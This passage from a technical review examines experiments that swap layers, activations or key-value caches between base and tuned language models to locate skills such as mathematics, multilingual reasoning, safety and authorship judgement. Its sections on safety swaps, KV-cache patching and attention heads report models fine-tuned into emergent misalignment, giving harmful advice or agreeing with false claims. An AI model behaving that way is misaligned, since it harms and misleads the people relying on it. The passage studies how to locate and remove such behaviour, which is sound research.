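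Bandarkar and colleagues found that the method worked with b between 3 and 5, and with u, t_b and t_u each between 0 and 2. At the upper end of these ranges, layers 0 to 4 and 30 to 31 come from the language expert, layers 5 to 6 and 28 to 29 are averages, and layers 7 to 27 come from the mathematics expert. At the lower end, only the first three layers come from the language expert. The hybrid tended to do better with more layers from the language expert when the base model was weak in the target language, as with Telugu.

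The transition zone is meant to avoid feeding the output of one expert's layer directly into a layer that was tuned separately. But it had no statistically significant advantage over using the mathematics expert's layers in the same places. Bandarkar and colleagues kept it in the method because they expected experts with more training to need it.

### Scores in four languages

The table gives MGSM scores as percentages, with the average first and the best single result in parentheses. "Plain averaging", also called model souping, means averaging all the weights of two experts. The scores for plain averaging and those in the last column are for the best setting.

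| Language | Base model | Language experts | Mathematics experts | Plain averaging | Hybrid, default setting | Hybrid, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 (25.6) | 29.5 (32.8) | 29.3 (32.0) | 32.4 (36.4) | 32.8 (37.2) |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 (22.4) | 20.1 (24.0) | 20.9 (26.4) | 22.7 (27.6) | 23.0 (27.6) |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 (35.2) | 38.3 (44.4) | 36.8 (38.4) | 37.1 (40.4) | 38.7 (45.2) |
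| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 (36.8) | 42.7 (44.8) | 38.7 (40.0) | 38.5 (40.8) | 40.1 (43.2) |

According to the abstract, the hybrids outperform the individual experts and other merging methods by 10 percent. In these results, the closest match to that figure is the relative gain over plain averaging. With the best settings, the hybrids' mean score over the four languages is 7 percent (2.2 percentage points) higher than that of plain averaging, or 12 percent (4.1 points) higher if only the best result in each language counts. The same hybrids score only 3 and 5 percent higher than the mathematics experts.

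With the default setting, the hybrids and the mathematics experts both average about 32.7 points across the four languages. The hybrids score almost 3 points higher in Swahili and Telugu, but about 1 point lower in Bengali and 4 lower in Japanese. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest the method may help lower-resource languages most, though they note that four languages are too few to establish this.

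Comparing the best results favours the hybrids somewhat, because they had more chances to score high by luck. The best hybrid score is the highest of nine pairs, while the best expert score is the highest of only three. In the last column, the experimenters could also choose among several settings for the hybrids. In Swahili, the default hybrids ranged from 29.6 to 36.4 and the mathematics experts from 27.2 to 32.8, so the choice of experts to combine matters about as much as the method.

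For Swahili, Bandarkar and colleagues also trained single models on the two datasets mixed together. Three such models scored between 31.6 and 32.8. Their average of 32.1 was almost the same as that of the default hybrids, though the best hybrid scored higher than any of them. In English mathematics, the hybrids did slightly worse than the mathematics experts, averaging 64.7 compared with 66.2.

### Do the outer layers carry the language skill?

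A natural interpretation, which Bandarkar and colleagues favour, is that the outer layers translate between the target language and an internal, largely English representation, while the middle layers do the mathematics. Earlier research they cite supports this, and their hybrids are consistent with it. But because both donors are tuned models, a hybrid gains the language expert's changes in the outer layers and loses the mathematics expert's changes there. An improvement in Swahili over the mathematics expert could come from either difference.

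Testing a mathematics expert with its outer layers reset to the base model would separate these effects. Bandarkar and colleagues built such models when choosing the layers, but they don't list the models' target-language scores beside those of the hybrids. They also don't report results for the opposite hybrid, with outer layers from the mathematics expert and middle layers from the language expert. If that hybrid did equally well, combining two experts would matter more than which layers came from each.

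In a side experiment, they averaged all twelve language experts and took the outer layers from this mixture instead of from an average of the three experts for the target language. The middle layers came from an average of the mathematics experts in both cases. The score fell from 32.8 to 29.6 in Swahili and from 40.4 to 36.0 in Bengali, which suggests that the outer layers contribute something specific to the language. But it fell by less than a point in Telugu and rose from 39.2 to 41.6 in Japanese, and there was only one hybrid of each kind.

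*Add Noise, Tasks, or Layers?* (2025) does include the reset control, for a different task. The models had to identify what a user wants from a request in a Norwegian dialect and mark the words that give the details. The experimenters trained a model on this task in English, then replaced its first two layers with layers from several Norwegian expert models. Most of these hybrids did about as well as the English model with the same two layers reset, or slightly better. The one donor that gave a clearer improvement had learned the task itself in Norwegian. For the other donors, most of the benefit apparently came from removing the English tuning.

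### Other ways of separating the skills

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, Bandarkar and Peng (2025) compared layer swapping with other ways of assigning language and mathematics to separate layers. They started from four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

The comparison included training on a mix of the two datasets, swapping layers between fully trained experts, and swapping layers between experts in which only the layers to be used in the hybrid had been trained. Bandarkar and Peng also devised a method that trains one model by alternating between the mathematics and language datasets, with each batch updating only the parameters assigned to its dataset. They expected this to work best, because the two sets of parameters could adapt to each other during training.

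These are the average MGSM scores in the three languages when the experimenters trained the weights directly:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.0 |
| Mathematics data only | 19.6 |
| Language data only | 20.3 |
| Mixed data | 20.4 |
| Swapping between partly trained experts | 20.4 |
| Alternating training | 21.0 |
| Swapping between fully trained experts | 21.5 |

Swapping between fully trained experts scored highest, but it beat mixed data by only 1.1 points, or fewer than three problems out of 250. The methods differed significantly in a rank-based test over the models and languages. But for each method that separates the skills, Bandarkar and Peng usually reported the best of three divisions of the parameters. This gives those methods a small advantage over mixed data, which has no division to choose. They acknowledge that the effects are small and attribute this to the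 extensive tuning their starting models had already received.

They also tested a reversed arrangement, but within single models instead of hybrids. They trained the models on English mathematics while freezing different sets of layers. The models scored 78.4 percent in English before training and 80.1 after training all layers. Training only the middle layers, with the bottom eight and top four frozen, gave 79.8. Training only those twelve outer layers gave 78.2, which is no measurable improvement. This supports locating mathematical skill in the middle layers, but even full training gained only 1.7 points, and the test doesn't show that language skill belongs in the outer layers.

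Attention mattered little for the mathematics gain. When Bandarkar and Peng reset all the attention matrices after training, along with the MLPs of the bottom six and top two layers, the score was still 79.8. The remaining middle MLPs were enough to keep most of the improvement, much as the MLP weights accounted for most of the refusals in Zong and colleagues' experiments.

### Reasoning models, and placements that failed

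Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, applied the method to models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Such models usually reason in English even when the question is in another language. Forcing them to reason in the user's language tends to reduce accuracy.

Lasbordes and colleagues trained a specialist for each of six languages on about 10 billion tokens, starting from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. All the specialists learned from versions of the same material, machine-translated from English. They then compared how training had changed each layer. In layers 13 to 22, the changes in different specialists pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. The similarity was much lower in the lowest and highest layers. The researchers inferred that the middle layers perform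 reasoning that is largely independent of language, and copied the English specialist's middle layers into the other specialists.

Lasbordes and colleagues moved blocks of ten English layers into the French specialist at seven depths to find the right position. Blocks near the bottom kept the reasoning in French but improved accuracy very little. Blocks that extended above layer 22 made the model stop reasoning in French. Only layers 13 to 22 improved accuracy and kept the reasoning in French. The same block failed in Chinese, where about 60 percent of the answers switched to English partway through, so they had to stop at layer 20.

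These failures reveal more about language than the successful hybrids of 2024 do. They show that English layers in the upper part of the network can change the language an otherwise French model reasons in. The boundary also varies by language, so a division that works for French may not work for others.

The next table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, with questions in the language named. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on questions and answers in that language but with reasoning in English. Lasbordes and colleagues treat this accuracy as the target.

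| Language | Language specialist | Hybrid | English specialist | Trained to reason in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 66.5 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 38.0 | 70.5 |

Lasbordes and colleagues chose layers 13 to 22 using the French benchmarks, so the French gain may be slightly inflated. They then used the same layers for German, Spanish and Swahili, where the gains of 2.1 to 2.6 points are a fairer test. When they built the French hybrid with middle layers from the German or Chinese specialist instead, it scored 72.1 or 72.3, no better than the French specialist alone. The gain therefore depends on the English donor and doesn't come from mixing layers alone.

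The Swahili results are the best evidence here that the outer layers carry language skill. The English specialist scores only 38.0 on Swahili questions. Replacing its layers 0 to 12 and 23 to 35 with those of the Swahili specialist produces the hybrid, which scores 69.1. The outer layers must therefore be able to supply most of what the English specialist lacked. But this swap replaces 26 of the 36 layers, so it locates the skill only roughly. Lasbordes and colleagues also don't report the opposite hybrid, with English outer layers and a Swahili middle.

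They repeated the French experiment with SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model from another family. The hybrid's average rose from 53.6 to 55.0, close to the 55.5 scored by the version that reasons in English. Most of the gain came from school mathematics and general knowledge, but the science score fell from 30.9 to 29.2.

### Safety in other languages

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, replaced the mathematics expert with a safety expert trained on 2,000 English examples. Training the language experts, which covered Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, had made the models less safe. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts rose from 46.0 to 53.9 percent, according to one of the two automatic judges. Taking the middle 20 layers from the safety expert reduced that share to 31.5 percent. The safety expert alone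 had a lower share, at 24.2 percent, so the hybrid makes sense only for a developer who also needs the language expert's skills.

The method helped Qwen3 8B less. The language experts gave unsafe answers 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent for the hybrids and 41.4 percent for the starting model, so the swap did little more than undo the damage from the language training. In Swahili, it didn't reduce the rate of unsafe answers, which was 73.4 percent before the swap and 74.8 percent after. The measured rate also depends heavily on the judge. For the original Llama model in Swahili, one judge rated 55.9 percent of the answers unsafe and the other 14.7 percent.

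Shin and Hwang also let an algorithm choose the layers. For each layer, it measures how much each expert changed the weights relative to the size of the base weights, as a share of that expert's total change. It then takes the layer from the expert with the larger share, or averages the two experts' layers if the shares are nearly equal. Compared with the fixed division, this reduced unsafe answers on Llama from 23.6 to 12.8 percent in Korean but increased them from 40.8 to 48.8 percent in Swahili, according to the first judge. Across both models, all four languages and both judges, the algorithm beat the fixed division in 11 of 16 comparisons, so it isn't reliably better.

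### Why the two experts' layers fit together

Bandarkar and colleagues think their experts were compatible because training was short, which should have kept the experts' internal states similar. This is plausible, given learning rates of only 0.00000002 to 0.0000002, but they didn't compare the internal states directly. They expected longer training or higher learning rates to make the transition zone necessary.

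The reasoning models test this prediction. Lasbordes and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, which is 250 times the highest rate in the earlier study, and far more data. They joined the layers without a transition zone, and the hybrids still worked. Experts can therefore train for much longer than those of Bandarkar and colleagues and remain compatible. However, these experts had all learned the same material in different languages, and their middle layers had changed in similar directions. Experts in unrelated skills might become incompatible sooner.

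Bandarkar and Peng point to another possible reason. Research on merging models has found that fine-tuning changes behave roughly linearly within individual layers, meaning that they can be added or scaled without disrupting one another. If so, a layer's change could remain useful even after the changes around it are removed. Their results fit this idea. Swapping layers between fully trained experts scored 21.5, compared with 20.4 for partly trained experts, in which the layers to be discarded had stayed frozen. Freezing might have been expected to help, because the remaining layers could not then come to rely on changes that the hybrid discards. In English mathematics, training everything and then resetting the unneeded parameters also did at least as well as freezing them from the start, though the advantage was never more than 0.4 points for the divisions used in the main experiments.

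## Preference-tuned behaviour: copying activations instead of weights

The experiments on refusal, language and mathematics moved weights from one model to another. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) instead used activation patching, which copies activations, to find which layers make a tuned model favour the answers that people prefer. Chaudhury concluded that the middle layers do. The evidence for this is weak, because patching can have its largest effect in the middle layers even when their weights aren't responsible, and some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile.

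### Patching Llama-3.2-1B layer by layer

The donor was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the recipient its base model, both with 16 layers. Chaudhury calls the donor preference-tuned and labels it "DPO" in the figures, after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the method section, however, he describes it as the product of supervised fine-tuning. The two models differ by everything Meta did after pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of instruction tuning.

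Chaudhury took 80 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless–Honest dataset, each with one answer that human annotators chose (y⁺) and one that they rejected (y⁻). The score for a prompt x is

Δlog p = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

which is positive if the model finds the chosen answer more likely. The model doesn't write anything itself in this test. Chaudhury ran both models on the same texts, replaced the base model's states at one layer with the tuned model's, computed the score again, and repeated this for every layer.

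The tuned states raised the score most in the middle layers and had little effect in the early and late ones. Chaudhury plots the effect for all layers but gives an exact average only for layer 9 (160.3). The effect grew steadily as Chaudhury mixed in more of the tuned state. Patching the base model with its own states, or with random noise, had almost no effect on the score. Putting base states into the tuned model also changed little.

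Chaudhury used LASSO, a regression method that sets the coefficients of unhelpful predictors to exactly zero, to identify the layers that matter. The predictors were the distances between the tuned and base states at each layer, and the outcome was the gain from patching. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as confirmation of a single bottleneck. But the coefficient was −0.18, so the gain was smaller for pairs on which the two models differed more at layer 8. The predicted change is only 0.18 for each standard deviation of distance, which is tiny if the gains are on the same scale as the 160 at layer 9. Distances at neighbouring layers also tend to rise and fall together, because all layers add to the same residual stream, and LASSO often keeps just one of several such predictors, more or less arbitrarily.

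The last test measured how many dimensions the effect needs. Chaudhury found the four directions that account for most of the variation in the tuned states at layer 9, rebuilt each state from only those four, and inserted it. The score rose by 161.6, as much as with the full states. Chaudhury concludes that alignment occupies very few dimensions. The text gives the four directions' share of the variance as about 15 percent, but the table beside it gives a ratio of 0.986. More seriously, a state rebuilt from four directions holds only four numbers per token, far less information than the upper layers normally need to predict text. If the score rises just as much with such a state, it may not be measuring how the model judges the two answers.

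Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers one model pair and a small part of one dataset, and that other architectures or prompts might give different results.

### What a peak in the middle means

As in the toy example, a copied state also includes the effects of the layers below it, so a peak at layer 12 could come from a change in layer 2. Even with flawless measurements, then, a peak at a middle layer wouldn't show that this layer's weights produce the behaviour.

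The change in effect from one layer to the next is more informative than the effect at any single layer. If the patch replaces the full residual stream at every token position, the effect at layer 12 minus the effect at layer 11 is what tuned layer 12 adds when every layer below it is tuned and every layer above it is base. This difference reflects the weights of layer 12, but it holds only in this arrangement.

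A full patch after the last layer should also make the hybrid score almost the same as the tuned model, because the recipient then contributes only its final normalization and output head. If late patches have little effect, the tuned and base models must score almost the same on these 80 pairs. The gain of 160 at layer 9 would then far exceed the tuned model's advantage over its base, so the patch would not be restoring anything that the tuned model does. The weak effect of the reverse patch also suggests that the two models score similarly.

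Alternatively, the patch may have covered only some token positions (Chaudhury doesn't specify). In that case, a peak in the middle layers would be likely even if tuning had changed all layers equally, because an early patch would contain little of the tuned model's computation and a late patch would leave too few layers for other positions to be affected by it.

Chaudhury also found that inserting states the tuned model produced while reading the chosen answers raised the score, while inserting states from the rejected answers lowered it. Chaudhury interprets this as a directed reward signal, but there may be a simpler explanation. The states also carry information about the words of the answer being read, and could make those words more likely without any preference being involved. Inserting the base model's own states from the chosen answers would test this. Chaudhury's self-patching control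 presumably kept the text the same, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

### Entity tracking and safety neurons

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment, which they called cross-model activation patching, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They gave Llama-7B lists of objects in seven boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. The base model was right 66 percent of the time. Two versions further trained on arithmetic were right 82 percent of the time, and they wanted to know why.

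They first identified 72 attention heads in the base model that together do the task. Some of these heads compute the position of the right object, others pass that position on, and the last group, the value fetchers, uses it to look up the object. The arithmetic models used largely the same heads, plus some others. Copying the output of the value fetchers from an arithmetic model into the base model raised the base model's accuracy to that of the arithmetic model. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably.

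Prakash and colleagues found it interesting that the base model could use these states, since tuning might have changed how the models encode information. But the value fetchers come last in the chain and their output already contains the object's name, so copying it also carries over the effect of any improvement in earlier heads. The result shows that better information reaches the end of the chain, but not which weights improved it.

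Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to safety in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. This study, which has also appeared as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, is the source of the earlier figure of 5 percent of neurons. They trained three base models with SFT on conversations, then used DPO to make them safer. They ranked the MLP neurons by how much their activations differed between the SFT and DPO models while answering. Then, as the SFT or base model wrote an answer, they replaced the activations of the 20,000 top-ranked neurons with those of the DPO model at every token.

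A separate model scored the harmfulness of the answers, with lower numbers meaning safer answers. These are the averages on the BeaverTails benchmark:

| Model | Base | Base, patched | SFT | SFT, patched | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2 | −7.2 | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.6 | −9.4 | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.1 | −8.1 | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 |

The patched SFT models came close to the DPO models. The patched base models recovered about two thirds of the difference between base and DPO, which is still a large effect from patching 3 to 6 percent of the neurons. Patching the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no effect. The patched models predicted ordinary text nearly as well as before.

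The experiment's design limits what it can show about location. Chen and colleagues used a tuning method that only rescales the activations of MLP neurons, because they wanted each neuron to keep its meaning. This method couldn't change attention weights, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary tuning would have changed them. The ranking also favours neurons in late layers, because a neuron's activation can change a great deal simply because its input has changed, and the effects of earlier changes accumulate through the layers. The top neurons they list for Llama 2 are mostly in layers 26 to 30 of 32, far above the layers that Chaudhury or Zong and colleagues identified.

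### Exchanging what a model has stored about the prompt

When a model generates an answer, it gets information about earlier tokens only through their stored attention keys and values, the key-value cache. Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped this cache between models in *KV-Cache Patching*. If a starting model shows a tuned behaviour when it generates from the tuned model's cache, then processing the prompt with the tuned weights is enough to produce the behaviour, even when the starting model's weights generate the answer.

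Their starting models were already instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, although the paper calls them "base". The experiment is therefore about narrow additions to an assistant. Loos and Eberle trained each model separately on 12 tasks, using LoRA:

- Four were conventions, such as always answering in German or writing without capital letters.
- Four were dispositions. Three of these came from training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics as well, an effect called emergent misalignment. The fourth was agreeing with false claims about geography.
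- Four were capabilities, such as extracting records in a fixed format or converting Georgian spelling into phonetic symbols.

The conventions generally transferred well with the cache. The weakest case, writing without capitals on Qwen2.5, reached only about 48 percent. The dispositions transferred substantially, but often needed the last token of the prompt or the tokens of the answer as well. For example, the medical-advice version of Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2 percent of the time. The starting model never did so by itself, but did 4.8 percent of the time when the tuned model supplied the cache for both the prompt and the answer. The capabilities mostly didn't transfer, apart from some success with phonetic conversion.

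The reverse exchange gave matching results. When only the prompt's cache came from the starting model, the tuned models mostly lost their conventions and dispositions but kept their capabilities. When the starting model also supplied the cache for the answer, the parsing task broke down, with 17 to 41 percent of answers ending in repetitive loops.

Loos and Eberle then extended the exchanged part of the cache one token at a time and measured how the model's predictions changed. Most of the change came at a few positions. In Qwen2.5, these included the model's name in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the conversation), the chat-template tokens marking whose turn it is, and the last token of the prompt. The user's request usually made little difference. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt, and nearly all the change for conventions and dispositions came at the template tokens just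 before the answer.

These tokens are the same in every training example, so Loos and Eberle suggest that tuning writes the behaviour into positions that are always present. Like Laubrock's patches for judgements of authorship and truth, the exchange locates a behaviour by its position in the prompt. It doesn't show which layers carry the behaviour, because it covers all layers at once.

The result also depends on how strongly the model was tuned. At the standard learning rate for these experiments, Qwen2.5 with German tuning stopped answering in German when it wrote from the starting model's cache. At 10 times that rate, it still answered in German 64 percent of the time, and at 20 times, 86 percent. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA had about the same effect as raising the LoRA learning rate eightfold. The most strongly trained of these models almost always answered in German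 itself, but its cache made the starting model do so only 21 percent of the time. The same behaviour can therefore depend mainly on how the prompt is read in one model and on how the answer is written in another.

Released chat models have usually been through much more training than these, so the results may not carry over to them, but Loos and Eberle cite two related findings on such models. In one, using the chat model's states only at the template tokens, and the base model's states everywhere else, recovered much of the chat model's predictions. In the other, most of the instruction-tuned models tested became more harmful when they reused their base model's cache.

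### Restoring attention heads in misaligned models

Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads behind emergent misalignment in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. As in the cache experiments, the model they call "Base" is instruction-tuned.

They chose the heads in three steps:

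1. For each misaligned model, they averaged the difference between its internal states on 50 misaligned answers and on 50 acceptable answers to the same prompts. This gave a direction in the residual stream that they associate with misalignment.
2. They copied the output of one head at a time from the misaligned model into the starting model, and measured how far the state at layer 23 of 36 moved in that direction.
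3. They ranked the 368 heads below that layer and kept the top five.

Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five in all three models. Haseeb and Tahir then generated answers from each misaligned model, replacing the outputs of the five chosen heads with those from the starting model. An automatic judge counted the answers that were coherent but misaligned. Each rate for the original models and the chosen heads comes from 144 answers, 16 for each of nine prompts.

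| Training data | Misaligned model | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random figures are averages over ten sets of five heads from the same layers. Replacing the chosen heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of the random sets did, and it didn't make the answers less coherent. The medical result is less certain than the other two because, with only nine prompts, the advantage over random heads could be anywhere from 2 to 20 percentage points.

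This shows that the misaligned models depend on these heads' outputs, but not that the heads are sufficient to produce misalignment. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the outputs of all five into the starting model, its state moved 22 to 52 percent of the way towards the misaligned model's, measured along the chosen direction. They didn't test whether the model would then write misaligned answers. They also point out that a head's output reflects changes in the layers before it, so the method can't identify which weight changes cause the misalignment. The heads may only be passing on a signal from elsewhere, like the heads that Sun and colleagues studied.

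### A small insertion can trigger an existing ability

Donor states that are sufficient for a behaviour may not contain it, as an experiment in the LessWrong forum post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* suggests. The experiment froze all the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base, a true base model with 36 layers, and trained only steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to its internal state at a given layer, whatever the input.

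The training used between 100 and 20,000 example conversations. It learned about 92,000 numbers with one vector per layer and about 276,000 with three, less than 0.01 percent of the model's parameter count. With the vectors, the base model answered questions, followed instructions and referred to itself as an AI assistant. On a small test of 25 tasks, judged by another language model, the best versions came close to the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B.

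Their main weakness was that the model sometimes failed to end its turn and went on to write the user's next message, especially in long or repetitive conversations. One of the better versions typically managed six to eight exchanges before this happened. The method was also unreliable. Two of the 11 training runs produced gibberish, and tripling the strength of the vectors tended to make the model answer in Spanish. The author warns that the judge's scores didn't entirely match their own impression of the different versions.

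A vector that stays the same for every input can't contain the answer to any particular question, so the base model must already have had the knowledge and most of the ability to hold a conversation. The vectors only made it use them. A transplanted state or layer that turns a base model into an assistant may likewise supply little more than a signal to behave like one.

The experiment doesn't show that ordinary tuning works like this. The vectors were much smaller than the difference between the base and instruction-tuned models' states, and the author suspects that the vectors and ordinary tuning work by very different mechanisms. The vectors also acted on every layer, so they don't indicate which depths matter.

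One way to tell a trigger from a stored ability is to check whether the recipient can already produce the behaviour when prompted. Loos and Eberle note that a prompt alone could match fine-tuning on many of their tasks, including all the conventions, which also transferred most easily. Extracting records in a fixed format was harder to transfer, and the tuned cache never made the starting model succeed at it. However, Loos and Eberle also cite work in which caches trained specifically for the purpose matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, so a cache can carry such an ability even if ordinary fine-tuning doesn't put it there.

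## Judging authorship and truth: joining lower and upper layers

A base model can hold the information that an answer needs and still not use it. Laubrock studied two judgements of this kind. SFT made the model worse at judging whether a human or an AI wrote a German text, and better at judging whether a negated statement is true. Laubrock stitched base and SFT checkpoints together to find the layers responsible. In the same pair of checkpoints, the lowest layers accounted for most of the change in one judgement, while the other depended more on layers near the middle. This is evidence that tuning does not act at a single depth, although the authorship results are fragile.

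The main stitching experiments used Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which have 32 layers each. Their developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of training, so the two models combined in each hybrid differ only by SFT. This makes each pair cleaner than the one in Chaudhury's patching experiment.

### The two judgements and their score

To test authorship judgments, Laubrock told the model that the following text came from either a human or an AI, quoted the text, and asked for one word, *Mensch* (human) or *KI* (AI). Laubrock ran the stitching experiment on two sets of texts. The first contains a human summary and a ChatGPT summary of each of 119 textbook chapters. The second contains 300 chat messages, 61 by students and 239 by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all cut to their first 25 words. Other researchers can't repeat the authorship half of the study because the human summaries are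 under copyright and nobody has yet asked the students for permission to publish their messages.

The truth judgement uses public data from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which compiled simple true and false statements, including negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The stitching experiments used 300 pairs of negated statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

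The models don't write anything in these tests. The authorship score of a text is

s = log P(KI) − log P(Mensch)

averaged over two prompts that name the options in opposite orders. The truth score compares "True" and "False" in the same way. To measure how well the scores separate the two classes, Laubrock uses d', a measure from signal detection theory that here depends only on how the scores rank the texts.

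Suppose three AI texts have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three human texts have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If we compare every AI text with every human text, the AI text has the higher score in 7 of the 9 comparisons. This proportion, 0.78, is the AUC (the area under the ROC curve), and

d' = √2 · z(AUC)

where z gives the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the curve below it. Here z is 0.76 and d' is 1.08. A random ranking gives a d' of 0, and a model that tends to rank human texts above AI texts has a negative d'. With 300 pairs of statements, the formula has a ceiling of 4.15, which means that the model ranks all or nearly all of them correctly.

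All six scores in the example are positive, so the model would answer "AI" every time, even though it ranks the texts fairly well. Laubrock found that real models often answer this uniformly. Across six model families and three sets of texts, the model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts in 23 of 36 cases. A change in d' therefore shows a change in what the model leans towards, which might not appear in its one-word answers.

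The texts contain plenty of usable evidence. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, reached a median d' of 3.70 on the textbook summaries. Classifiers that use only word frequencies also separated those texts almost perfectly. The models' own answers were far worse, both before and after tuning.

### Authorship: the lowest layers can undo the judgement

On the textbook summaries, SFT lowered d' from +0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2. In comparisons between a human and an AI text, this corresponds to a drop from 62 to 49 percent correct for Apertus and from 47 to 36 percent for OLMo 2. Later training stages hardly changed these values.

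If SFT had only changed how the top of the network turns its state into an answer, the late stack would decide how well a hybrid judges. But in Apertus, the first eight layers mattered more:

| Layers 1 to 8 | Layers 9 to 32 | d', textbook summaries | d', chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | base | +0.43 | −0.23 |
| SFT | base | −0.50 | −0.31 |
| base | SFT | +0.59 | −0.27 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | −0.73 |

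On the summaries, putting eight SFT layers under 24 base layers eliminated the base model's discrimination, and putting eight base layers under 24 SFT layers restored it. The tuned lower layers are therefore sufficient and necessary for the decline. The same was true of OLMo 2, where the first 6 SFT layers produced the full deficit (−0.48) and the first 16 base layers restored the base level (−0.01). When Laubrock moved the cut in smaller steps, the change was gradual, occurring over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and layers 1 to 14 in OLMo 2.

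The upper SFT layers in Apertus seem to compensate for some of the damage. They raise d' by 0.46 with SFT lower layers but by only 0.16 with base lower layers. Testing only the upper layers would have shown a slight improvement and missed the decline.

On the chats, by contrast, neither the lower 8 nor the upper 24 SFT layers in Apertus changed d' by more than 0.08 on their own, but together they lowered it by 0.50. This is close to the AND gate in the toy example. The base model showed the decline only when its first 16 layers came from the SFT model (−0.70).

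In OLMo 2, SFT improved the judgement of the chats from −0.07 to +0.38. Replacing the bottom four layers of the SFT model with base layers removed most of this gain, lowering the result to +0.10. Replacing the bottom eight layers of the base model with SFT layers produced no gain (−0.07), while replacing 16 produced about three quarters of it (+0.27). The early SFT layers are therefore necessary but not sufficient for the improvement on the chats, and how deep the change goes depends on the kind of text, even when the question stays the same.

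Both the attention parts and the MLPs of the early layers contributed. Laubrock put the base model's attention parts back into the first eight layers of the Apertus SFT model and got a d' of +0.17 on the summaries. The base model's MLPs gave +0.18, and both together gave +0.59. In OLMo 2, the MLPs of the first 16 layers restored almost everything (−0.09) and the attention parts much less (−0.35). The MLPs' advantage in the refusal transplants by Zong and colleagues therefore reappears only in OLMo 2.

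Another problem is that the decline the stitching experiment locates in OLMo 2 depends on the wording of the question. The finished model's d' on the summaries was 0.32 lower than the base model's with the original prompt, but 0.18 higher with a paraphrased one. The decline in Apertus was less sensitive to Laubrock's rewording of the prompt.

OLMo 2 is also an odd choice for German texts. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) states that the model isn't trained for multilingual tasks, and describes experiments with removing all multilingual data from the SFT stage for that reason. In the SFT collection that Laubrock searched, only 992 of more than 939,000 conversations were in German. A change in the model's German authorship judgements may be a side effect of training on other things in English.

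### Negated statements: a repair nearer the middle

Before SFT, both models judged negated statements poorly. Across all 748 pairs, d' was 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus, and both models almost always answered "False". Yet a probe on the state at the prompt's last token perfectly separated true statements from false ones.

A likely reason for the poor answers is that negation reverses the usual relation between truth and probable text. In Marks and Tegmark's example, the language model LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", although France makes the sentence false. Across their negated statements about cities, truth and text probability had a correlation of −0.63. A model that only checks whether the city and country belong together will judge these statements incorrectly.

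The internal states of the two base models fit this explanation. When Laubrock trained a probe on affirmative statements and applied it to negated ones, the probe ranked the negated statements in the wrong order, with a d' of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After SFT, the same procedure gave +0.69 and +3.05. No one has tested whether the base models' answers agreed with this probe on individual statements.

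*Decoded but Unused* reports a similar case for moral judgements. A pretrained model already represented how someone had framed an event, but this representation had no causal effect on the model's judgement. In the instruction-tuned version, the representation was much better aligned with the judgement and could affect it.

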